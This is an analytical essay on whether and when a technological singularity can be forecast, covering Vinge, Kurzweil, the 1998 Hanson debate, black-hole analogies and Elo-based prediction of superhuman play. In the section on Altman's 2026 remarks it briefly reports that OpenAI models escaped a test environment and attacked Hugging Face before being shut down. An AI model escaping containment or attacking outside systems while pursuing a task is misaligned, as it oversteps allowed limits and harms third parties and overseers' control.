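In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had accepted a similar range from Hans Moravec, who estimated that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, and that the gap might therefore be a factor of ten billion.

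If hardware had gone on doubling every eighteen months, the smaller gap would have closed in 15 years and the larger one in 50. Vinge thought that with the larger gap the singularity might never happen. In that scenario, engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and its performance would level off before it matched the brain's.

It is consistent to date an event and deny all foresight beyond it, just as a driver can judge a fog bank to be a mile away without knowing what is in it. The date depends on hardware and human research, which people have some experience of forecasting, but what comes afterwards depends on the decisions of minds that do not exist yet. Vinge also expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers involved, and a range of 25 years leaves room for that.

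Vinge's barrier stays at one event, so people can see less far ahead as they approach it, whereas a weather forecaster can see about equally far ahead on any day. The end of Vinge's predicted range was 37 years away in 1993 and is about four years away in October 2026. In the essay's abstract, he made a stricter forecast, that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, but it is hard to say whether the forecast failed, because he gave no test for recognising the means before somebody succeeds in using them.

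Vinge is less consistent about what lies beyond the barrier, because he makes several predictions about it. He expected that there would still be plenty of work for machines of about human ability. Near the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicts that strongly superhuman entities will probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow, and that a mind that lives indefinitely will have to grow or become like a repeating tape loop. He offers some of this as analogy, but if any of it is better than a guess, the future is not completely unknowable. The predictions fit his milder 2005 statement much better.

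In 2005 Vinge also told the programmers that people should not trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", though his own date rested on one. He advised working out several credible scenarios and watching for signs of each. His scenarios included a hard takeoff, in which the transition takes days or hours, and a soft takeoff, in which it takes years and people might have time to plan. In his 2007 talk he added a future in which nobody works out how to write the software. Large projects fail more and more spectacularly, demand for faster hardware falls, and in 2040 ageing enthusiasts in old people's homes are still asking where the singularity is. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

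### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast is the kind of trend extrapolation that Vinge warned the programmers about. He defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, describes this as vaguer than the older definition based on machine superintelligence and the breakdown of prediction. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) gives a sharper test, by which the singularity begins when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow.

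In *The Six Epochs* Kurzweil says that the changes will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history" from the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity. He expects people to merge with their machines and become vastly smarter. Those who do would keep pace with the changes and have no reason to see a rupture.

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage provides the tools for making the next. He says the rate at which people change their basic technical approaches doubles every decade, and the power of information technology, by measures such as computing per dollar, doubles about every year. He adds that this second rate is itself rising, because cheaper and better computers attract more money for research.

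Kurzweil uses the first rate to claim that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. Smooth doubling every ten years gives about 14,800. You get his figure if you count each whole decade at the pace of its last year. The same shortcut explains why *The Law of Accelerating Returns* fits a century of progress into 25 years, when smooth doubling would take about thirty. These differences are small for a forecast of this kind. The bigger problem is that nobody can measure a "year of progress", so nobody can check the forecast. Computing per dollar is measurable, and Kurzweil relied on an 85-year chart of it in a 2024 interview in the NZ Herald.

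Another chart in the 2005 book covers milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic, and the points fall roughly on a straight line. One objection is that Kurzweil chose the milestones. He replies that fifteen lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis also merged events from such lists into 28 clusters and found the same progression.

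The reply deals with Kurzweil's personal taste but not with a bias that everyone who compiles such lists may share. People know recent history in finer detail, so they divide it more finely. Combining lists cancels the quirks of each compiler and leaves a common bias where it was. (The lists are also not all independent, since two of the fifteen are Modis's own.)

The shape of the line adds to the suspicion. Life began about four billion years ago, and complex cells took another two billion. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before the book, and the Web took another fourteen. In both cases the gap is about half the age of the earlier event. If that held throughout, infinitely many milestones would fit before the present. Kurzweil's law describes exponential growth, but this growth is hyperbolic. It becomes infinite in the year someone draws the chart, so a chart that divided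 up the past the same way in 1500 would have ended in 1500.

Kurzweil also answers the objection that exponential growth always stops, as it did for rabbits in Australia. He agrees that each technology has its limits, but says that engineers look for a replacement when they see the end coming. By his count, the shrinking of transistors on flat chips was the fifth technology to carry the exponential growth of computing, and three-dimensional molecular computing would be the sixth. He puts the physical limits very far away, at 10⁴² calculations per second for a two-pound computer, or about 10¹⁶ times the capacity of all human brains together. Such distant limits leave room for more growth, but they do not show that the sixth technology will be ready when the fifth runs out, and a ten-year gap would delay everything he forecasts by ten years.

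### What singles out 2045

An exponential curve has no special date. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable, but its position depends on how the graph is drawn. If a quantity doubles every year, it reaches a tenth of the graph's height about 3.3 years before the right-hand edge, whether the graph ends in 2005 or 2045. In 2005 he wrote that the trends were beginning to reach the knee. In the 2024 book, as quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he writes that people are "finally getting to the steep part of a fifty-year-old exponential trend".

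An exponential curve has no special point, so a dated forecast has to take its date from something outside the curve. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water and returns a few weeks later, after seven doublings, to find the lake covered and his fish dead. The owner could have predicted the day if he had measured the growth, so his surprise came from poor reasoning and not from any barrier to prediction. But the day is special only because the lake has a limited size, which the growth curve doesn't determine.

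For 2045, the total computing power of human brains takes the place of the lake. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book, and its main steps are these:

1. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world then spends about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, so one year's production comes to at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
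3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶, so one year's production is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil says the singularity will not come in the early 2030s because intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough, but that the billionfold expansion he expects in the 2040s will be enough. AI Impacts finds no reason why the events of the 2040s should transform society profoundly when those of the early 2030s do not, and suggests that a billionfold makes more sense as an upper bound. It also points out that Kurzweil compares a year's production of computers with all existing brains, when he should compare the total stock of computers, and that he never measures software progress against hardware progress.

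The threshold of a billion affects Kurzweil's date much less than the pace of growth does. Between the early 2030s and 2045, computing per dollar has to grow by a factor of a billion, which is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. At that pace, a threshold of a million would make the date only about four years earlier. If computing per dollar kept doubling once a year, it would reach the billionfold threshold around 2062. So the 2045 date depends on Kurzweil's claim that the rate of growth is itself growing.

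The other date, 2029, is when Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation. He expected supercomputers to have sufficient hardware by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* he says that scientists will have finished reverse-engineering the brain by 2029. The leading AI systems of 2026 instead learned mostly from text and other data, so the method differed from the one he expected, even if the date turns out to be right.

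Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, but changed somewhat what he expects to happen in 2045. He told Science Friday that he had first predicted 2029 in 1999. Publishers Weekly describes 2045 in the new book as the point at which people add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to their brains. According to a blog post by Smith, Kurzweil defined the singularity in 2005 as an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions through merger with machines, and in 2024 as a "millions-fold" expansion. The two figures may not refer to the same moment. If they do, Kurzweil reduced the predicted expansion by a factor of about a million, equivalent to twenty years of growth at one doubling a year, without changing the date.

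### Seeing past an event horizon

Kurzweil accepts that the future after 2045 is hard to predict. In his 2005 questions and answers, he compares the singularity to a black hole, whose event horizon is hard to see beyond. But physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one, and he believes human thinking is also powerful enough to gain "meaningful insights" into what follows the singularity. In 2024 he told the NZ Herald that people cannot anticipate what something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain would do.

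The comparison with physics makes futurists' predictions about the singularity seem better founded than they are. Physicists base their claims about the inside of a black hole on general relativity, which has passed many tests outside black holes. Futurists have no tested theory of what superhuman minds will want or do. Kurzweil's growth law covers, at most, how much computing those minds will have.

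Kurzweil accepts this division in a way. Asked how he can forecast technology when single projects are so unpredictable, he compares it to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very reliably. He says nobody can tell which company or technical standard will win, but the overall capability of information technology follows a smooth curve.

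Averaging works far better in a gas than across companies. Random variation, relative to the total, shrinks with the square root of the number of independent parts. It is about one part in a hundred billion for the roughly 10²² molecules in a glass of air. For a hundred companies, it would be one part in ten if they were independent, but they copy one another and depend on the same investors. Kurzweil's better evidence is the historical record, in which he says the price-performance of computing improved smoothly for a century, through wars and a depression.

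Even a reliable curve for computing would not predict what people achieve with the computers. Kurzweil connects the two by arguing that information technology will eventually underlie everything of value, including medicine. His medical forecasts have done badly. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when people would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. Neither was possible by the end of the decade. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recalls that in 2009 he expected technology to be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which doesn't seem to have happened. In his own gas analogy, such forecasts are like predicting the paths of particular molecules, which is harder than predicting the behaviour of the gas as a whole.

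### "We are in the singularity"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity* with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". For Vinge and Kurzweil, the horizon limits what people can see from outside. Altman uses the term for a point of no return that has little to do with foresight, since he still makes forecasts after claiming we have passed it. He expected AI systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027.

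Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean that AI had begun to improve itself. Altman more carefully says that researchers use existing AI tools to build better ones. He calls this a "larval version" of self-improvement, which is different from a system rewriting its own code without help.

Altman's essay mainly claims that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, and that the rate of progress would be very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. His one real claim of unpredictability is that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. He is confident about daily life, and says that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

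Altman also writes that progress always looks vertical to someone looking forward and flat to someone looking back, although it is "one smooth curve". This is true of any exponential curve. If a quantity doubles every year, then in any given year its rise over the past ten years is slightly less than its current level, while its rise over the next ten is about a thousand times that level.

A year later, in late July 2026, Altman nevertheless singled out a moment, saying in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that "this is the moment". The interview appeared shortly after news that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about the attack and other recent advances. Quiroz-Gutierrez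 (2026) reports both remarks in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* and takes "singularity" to mean AI that surpasses humans.

That reading fits Altman, who spoke in the same interview about looking beyond superintelligence to whatever comes next. He also predicted that the results would be "hugely positive", so he was not claiming that the future had become unpredictable. Musk's five words could mean speed, superintelligence or a loss of foresight, and it is unclear from the sentence which he meant.

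Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity had not arrived. He applied another standard, which requires AI to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had escaped from the test environment, but they were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez also contrasts Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, which he describes as one where progress becomes impossible to predict. That description fits what Vinge told *Wired* in 1995 much better than it fits Kurzweil, who has published dated predictions for decades.

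## The 1998 debate on whose horizon it is

Vinge told *Wired* that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity, but he did not say to whom. The economist Robin Hanson thought the idea had started thousands of conversations but very little careful criticism, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Anyone could then join the discussion from 6 to 20 September on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Hanson (1998), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, lists I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec among those invited, but none of them commented. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments under the same title in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

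Vinge wrote that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. People in this group most often complained about unknowability.

### Bostrom's three claims

Nick Bostrom, whom Sandberg credits with dividing the definitions into three groups, found three claims in the word "singularity": verticality (technical progress so fast that its curve looks almost vertical), superintelligence and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge's definition included them all. If the first two came true and people had foreseen the results quite well, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom calls this a purely verbal question, but he thinks it unfortunate that some people make unpredictability a defining feature, because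 it stops them thinking.

He also points out that the third claim rules out any knowledge of the later world, which is stronger than saying that people know little about it now. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. The claim could still be true, but it is awkward for anyone who holds it and also gives advice, as Vinge did. In his reply to Hanson, Vinge wrote that if the transition is slow, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death".

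Bostrom's own suggestion for prediction, the "track hypothesis", goes roughly like this:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
2. It will have no reason to change its most basic values. The idea that any sufficiently clever being will rebel and pursue something worthier is at most a fact about human psychology.
3. Its technology will let it make the world conform to those values.
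4. The world will therefore settle into a state that contains as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values. Bostrom calls such a state an attractor.

An observer can forecast the attractor by listing the values that influential people will probably hold when somebody builds the first superintelligence, without having to follow any superhuman reasoning. Bostrom says that a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches would be possible, but that it is hard to see why anyone would build one.

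This argument is attractive because it replaces a question about minds nobody has met with a question about people. Its weak point is the first step. Bostrom concedes that the builders might give the machine values they did not intend, but he treats this as a serious mistake that they can avoid. If such mistakes are common, knowing the builders' values does little to help predict where the world is going. He also suspects that independent agents will not compete for long. If they do, the result will depend on bargaining or conflict as well as on what each agent wants.

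Even a correct forecast of this kind would leave much unknown. Bostrom notes that an observer who knew the value might be unable to work out which physical arrangement maximises it. She might also know in the abstract that the future holds extreme pleasure without knowing what it would feel like. The hypothesis also gives no dates. But if the builders can do what the first step requires, it still contradicts the claim that nothing can be known.

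### Goldfish and insects

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that this comparison ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that no creature can understand anything about one far above it. In his view, the important division is between minds that can think abstractly and minds that cannot. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, from much more restricted ones. Goldfish seem to have no abstract comprehension, so their failure to understand people is not evidence that people would fail to understand posthumans.

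Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, used an analogy with computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can do things that one with 4 kilobytes cannot, but only because it has more memory, whereas any computer differs from a wristwatch in kind. Sullivan saw no reason to believe that a superhuman would differ from humans in kind, and he thought that an open-minded person could understand anything a superhuman did, given time and data.

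The words "eventually" and "given time" are important here. A patient person with enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand, but at one step a second, she would need about 32 years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that does a billion steps a second. She might also finish without understanding why the program did what it did. Generality therefore gives her access to the reasoning in principle, but not a forecast before the event. The argument supports Hanson's own claim fairly well, since he claims only that people can understand the general nature of other minds. He adds that a group can understand things that no single member does, so humanity isn't bound by the limits of one person's memory.

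In the list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney argues that people may be able to predict a few simple things about posthumans, at the level of detail that people can handle. He draws an analogy with insects. He grants that they probably understand nothing, but says the model of the world built into them often works when they meet humans. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive around humans without predicting anything about human conversation or politics.

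This is a good answer to anyone who says that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one, but it is less comforting than Finney makes it sound. The butterfly's rule is older than people and comes from millions of generations in which insects with worse rules died. Humans meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would have no such history. Cockroaches and lice are also a biased sample, because they are species that did well out of human company. A lesser mind can predict some of what a greater one does and still miss the decision that affects it most. An insect in a marsh, for example, cannot anticipate that people will drain the marsh.

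### How much prediction is enough

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He considered an event predictable to some degree if people have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the American election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By this standard, Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to say that people can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by superhuman machines.

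Nielsen's standard should require probabilities that beat a baseline, not just unequal ones. Someone can produce unequal probabilities without any knowledge, and whether probabilities are equal depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If the outcomes are "the machines leave us alone" and "they do not", equal probabilities give the first outcome 50%. If the outcomes are "they leave us alone", "they help" and "they harm", the first outcome gets a third.

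His best examples do rest on knowledge. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will do it. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have shown that a problem called Succinct Circuit Value cannot be solved efficiently on an ordinary or quantum computer. These results limit what any future mind can do, however clever, and the 1982 proof suggests that people can find more such limits in theories they already have.

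They do not show what superhuman minds will choose to do within the limits. Nielsen admits he is not sure anyone can say much about future political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast in present society. He also notes that understanding something does not guarantee that we can predict it, so Hanson could be right about comprehension and Vinge about prediction.

The LessWrong glossary entry *Event Horizon Thesis* by steven0461 (2012) supports the strong claim with the usual argument that only a superintelligence could always predict a superintelligence. This is plausible, but only because of the word "always", and it doesn't rule out an ordinary person predicting some of what a superintelligence does or what will result. In 1998, a member of the Extropians list had gone further, writing that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a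 wind-up toy. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

In the same post, Hanson says that anyone who believes in a barrier has to show that there is a special time *S*, where forecasts made before *S* about times after *S* are harder than the length of the gap explains. Prediction always gets harder as the gap grows, so old predictions about the distant future would look silly even without an *S*, and pointing to them isn't enough.

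### What Vinge gave up

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some more years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He called this the mild form of the claim. He said his intuition still favoured the strong form, but that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson.

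Vinge had even begun to find something like Hanson's view more plausible over the previous five or ten years. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, including much of what people call creativity. A superhuman mind might be built the same way, with a self-aware part no deeper than a person and vast processing underneath. It would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge described it using Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of simpler agents. The top agent would make decisions based on what the others sent up, and only the organisation as a whole would be superhuman.

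This concession is larger than it looks. People could perhaps talk to the top agent and understand its reasons as well as they understand one another's. But if those reasons amounted to "my intuition said so", people would learn little about what the agent would do next, and the agent might not know either.

On 7 September Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and said it was hard to object to the milder phrase. He thought the dispute was now about timing, because most thoughtful people would agree that descendants a billion years away are very difficult to imagine, while Vinge expected changes of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines. By 16 September Hanson had given up on the discussion he had planned. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his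 opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come.

Hanson is a little unfair, since Vinge's second point does make a claim about understanding. But the claim is hard to test. Like "unpredictable", "less understandable" depends on the observer, and Vinge had not said whether he meant people with their present brains or people who improve along with the machines.

### A horizon that moves

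Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher, was the commentator who started from the observer. He wrote that every prediction has an observer who estimates chosen quantities for a certain time ahead. He preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, can be entered at many points and keeps moving. He also thought that most people had already reached it. They might predict population, the weather or oil prices fairly well, but these no longer measured the progress of civilisation, which depended on a tangle of ideas, technologies and institutions that nobody had a good model of.

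The second part of Chislenko's claim is doubtful, because he also says that most people have never tried to understand how the system changes. If so, they have not lost any ability to foresee those changes, and their horizon has not moved. He also dismisses the quantities that people can predict as irrelevant, which makes unpredictability easy to find. He explains more convincingly why a break so often seems near. People pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to slow down. In his account, they watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed, each time treating all earlier history as preparation for that one explosion. Vinge agreed that this happens, but argued that computing deserves special attention because it may lead to superhuman intelligence.

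Michael Lorrey went furthest, defining a singularity as the limit of what a person at a given level can imagine, in one of the posts that Finney and colleagues contributed to the list. He argued that as people approach a time that now looks incomprehensible, their intelligence also rises and the limit moves further away, so the singularity is "ALWAYS in the future". But people who fall too many software generations behind can no longer understand the leaders, and he thought the internet was already beyond the horizon for some people in 1998.

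Three days later Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon and not a singularity. He still kept the word "singularity", for two reasons. First, "horizon" sounded to him like earlier technical changes, to which the flexible human mind had adapted, while he expected this change to be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests a traveller who remains the same person. A four-cell embryo becomes a child who in some sense includes the embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo's horizon had widened. Vinge also imagined minds made of many processes that join and separate, for which it might be unclear who was travelling.

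His first reason concerns people who stay as they are, and he admits that enhanced people might cope easily with the change, so it doesn't refute Lorrey's point. The second is more serious, because Lorrey's argument follows one observer through time. If the being who sees further in 2050 is somebody else, her foresight doesn't help the person who was puzzled in 1998. This matters less for an institution. A weather service can replace all its staff and computers over fifty years and still be said to forecast further ahead than it once did.

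### Testing the receding horizon

Lorrey drew a chart but gave no numbers, so here is an invented example. Let the level of progress be

*P*(*t*) = 1/(*t*₀ − *t*)

which is the hyperbolic growth of von Foerster's equation and becomes infinite at *t*₀. Suppose that an observer can grasp things up to *m* times her own level. If she keeps up with progress, her level is always *P*(*t*), and she can see ahead to the time when progress reaches *m* · *P*(*t*). That time is

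(*t*₀ − *t*) · (1 − 1/*m*)

years away. With *m* = 2, she sees 25 years ahead when *t*₀ is 50 years off, and 5 years ahead when it is 10 years off. She always sees exactly one doubling.

A second observer stops improving 50 years before *t*₀. She can never understand more than twice the level of progress at that moment. Progress reaches that limit 25 years later, so her horizon has a fixed date, after which she can't understand even the present. The table shows how many years ahead these two observers can see, compared with observers of progress that grows exponentially, doubling every 25 years.

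| Years since the start | Hyperbolic growth, observer keeps up | Exponential growth, observer keeps up | Either kind of growth, observer stopped at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 25 | Horizon passed |
| 49 | 0.5 | 25 | Horizon passed |

Lorrey is right about exponential growth. The horizon of an observer who keeps up is always 25 years away, and no point on the curve could serve as Hanson's special time *S*. With hyperbolic growth, Lorrey is right only if the distance to the horizon is measured in doublings. Measured in years, the horizon gets closer, and a sharper mind doesn't help much. An observer with *m* = 1,000 can at first see all but the last 18 days of the 50 years before *t*₀, but she can never see beyond *t*₀.

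The answer changes again if her thinking speeds up in step with progress, so that she thinks at normal speed at the start, twice as fast when progress has doubled, and so on. The time between her present and her horizon then always contains about 35 years of her own thinking (50 · ln 2), whether the horizon is 25 calendar years away or six months away. The time before *t*₀ contains an infinite amount of her thinking, so by her own clock she never arrives, as Lorrey said, while people who think at the old speed see the date pass. No real mind could speed up without limit, so this can hold only for part of the way to *t*₀.

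An observer who falls slightly behind can keep her grasp of the present for a long time. Suppose her level rises by only 87% each time progress doubles. With *m* = 2, she loses that grasp after ten doublings, which take 250 years on the exponential curve. On the hyperbolic curve, the tenth doubling comes 18 days before *t*₀.

The example treats progress and understanding each as a single number, which is what Hanson objected to in the goldfish analogy. It also assumes that anyone who can understand something can foresee it. If Hanson is right that abstract thought lets a person understand much larger minds, *m* is very large, and even the observer who stands still keeps up for many doublings.

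### What an event horizon is in physics

The horizon in Lorrey's argument behaves like the horizon at sea, which retreats as a person sails towards it and is farther away when she looks from higher up. From 2 metres above the water she sees about 5 kilometres, and from 8 metres about 10. Writers on the singularity usually mean the event horizon of a black hole instead.

A black hole forms when a large enough star collapses until, as the Long Now Foundation describes it, escaping its gravity would require moving faster than light. An outside observer watching a probe fall in receives its signals redder and at longer and longer intervals, and never receives the one it sends as it crosses the event horizon. By its own clock, the probe crosses at an ordinary moment. After that it cannot return or send anything out, and it soon reaches the centre, where the equations of general relativity give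 an infinite density.

The blog post *The event horizon is near* suggests that Kurzweil's singularity is better described as an event horizon, because it looks like a singularity to an outsider but always seems to lie further down to somebody falling in. The post jokes that a person near a real black hole would be torn apart. That is true of small black holes, but the one in the centre of the Milky Way has the mass of about four million suns, and the stretching force on a human body at its horizon would be around a ten-thousandth of the body's ordinary weight. A person crossing that horizon would notice nothing, and the darkness would still seem to be below them.

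This fits the technological case well in one respect. The outsider corresponds to a person who stays as she is and the falling observer to one who is enhanced, and they disagree about whether anything special happens at the boundary. But the falling observer crosses at a definite moment of her own time, while the outsider never sees her do it. The example of hyperbolic growth reverses this, since the slow outsider sees *t*₀ arrive and the insider whose thinking keeps speeding up never reaches it.

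A more serious difficulty is that an event horizon blocks signals, but forecasting does not depend on signals from the future. A weather forecaster works from the present state of the air and a theory of how it changes. In the same way, a physicist who knew what had fallen into a black hole could use general relativity to calculate what happens inside, at least until close to the centre, even though the event horizon would stop her from checking the answer.

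In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil uses Hawking radiation, a faint glow that black holes should give off, to argue that they are not completely closed to outsiders. Many physicists think this radiation carries coded information about what fell in. Forecasters have no similar source of information from the future.

Vinge's barrier therefore has more in common with the singularity at the centre of a black hole, where the theory stops giving usable answers. In 1998 he explained the word as meaning a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". The slides for Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, add that in physics the rules change profoundly at such a place.

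If that is the right image, the limit belongs to a particular model, and a better model might remove it. Most physicists expect a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics to remove the limit for black holes. Like Sandberg, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, compares technological singularities with those in physics. He adds that singularities can be a sign of new regularities about to appear, but that we can't tell from them what these will be. This is consistent with Vinge's mild claim but doesn't support the strong one.

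### A singularity in the past

If the barrier depends on the observer and her model, somebody may have passed one already. Vinge recalled that at an AI conference in 1982, a man in the audience said that one version of the singularity, in which people and their machines together form a single superhuman organism, had happened centuries ago.

Sullivan argued for something similar on the Extropians list. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or the spreadsheet program Excel. Firms and markets produced both by letting people cooperate on a scale that no mind could take in. Language, writing, money and law had made this possible. A chief executive's decisions depend on more earlier work than any human could do alone. "The Singularity happened already," Sullivan concluded, at least as far as superhuman beings and achievements are concerned. He allowed that if people's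 minds merged, a novelist might still be unable to imagine the result, even while economists saw only a modest rise in national income.

Firms are superhuman in a limited way. A company of 100,000 people can do 100,000 person-years of work in one year if the work can be divided, but not if each step depends on the one before. Its members also talk and read at human speed, so outsiders have time to react. A machine that thought a million times faster than people would have neither limit.

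Anyone who accepts Sullivan's examples has to give up the strong claim about unknowability. People predict the behaviour of large firms every day, sometimes well. Nobody outside an aircraft maker could design its next airliner, but many people could estimate how many airliners it will deliver next year.

Hanson had invited the statistician Cosma Shalizi to comment, but he did not. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi wrote that the singularity had already happened, that people call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He argued that technology in those years grew too unpredictably for long-range extrapolation and changed nearly every part of life, while markets and bureaucracies became vast, inhuman systems for processing information.

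Shalizi's case holds up better than Chislenko's, because people had some ability to predict the future before they lost it. In the farming age, world output doubled about every nine centuries on Hanson's estimate, so a forecast of no change over thirty years was only about 2% too low on average, though plagues and famines could make it much less accurate in a particular place. In the later twentieth century, world output roughly tripled in thirty years. Forecasting no change had become useless, and a farmer in 1700 had no experience from which to guess what rule would replace it. Economists who came after the change found that assuming steady growth predicts total output fairly well. They were no cleverer than the farmer, but they had seen the new pattern for long enough to extrapolate it.

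## Chess and Go: foreseeing the winner without foreseeing the moves

In 1998 the debaters could observe superhuman play in only one narrow field, chess. The year before, IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Both games leave a full record of moves and results, so researchers can check what weaker players can foresee about much stronger ones.

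### Naming every move

Vinge ran into the problem when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's recollection and gives the reason in terms of chess:

1. Suppose you could always tell which move Deep Blue would make in a given position.
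2. On your own turn, you could ask what Deep Blue would do in your place, and do that.
3. You would then play as well as Deep Blue.
4. You don't play as well as Deep Blue, so you can't always tell which move it would make.

This leaves open how often a player can predict the machine's move. Suppose she correctly predicts Deep Blue's move nine times out of ten and picks a losing move the tenth time. In a game of 40 moves she makes about four losing moves, so Deep Blue beats her nearly every time, although she can predict most of what it does. If her predictions are independent, her chance of predicting all 40 moves is about 1.5%. If she is right only four times out of ten, the chance is about one in eight million billion.

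### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky replies that an observer who can't foresee the path may still foresee the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he describes a friend driving him to the airport. He can't guess which way the friend will turn at the next junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took different turns. As a program gets more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact moves and more sure of the result, a state of mind Arbital calls "Vingean uncertainty".

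Elo ratings, which chess and Go players use to compare their strength, put numbers on the second half of this. A player's rating rises when she wins and falls when she loses. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a lead of *D* points gives the stronger player an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The table also shows how well an observer who knows the ratings can forecast the winner, measured by the Brier score against a baseline of 50%, assuming no draws.

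| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Skill in forecasting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 27% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 67% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 96% |

When two players' ratings differ by 800 points, anyone with a list of ratings can forecast the result almost perfectly, even without knowing how the pieces move, but the list won't help them predict the next move.

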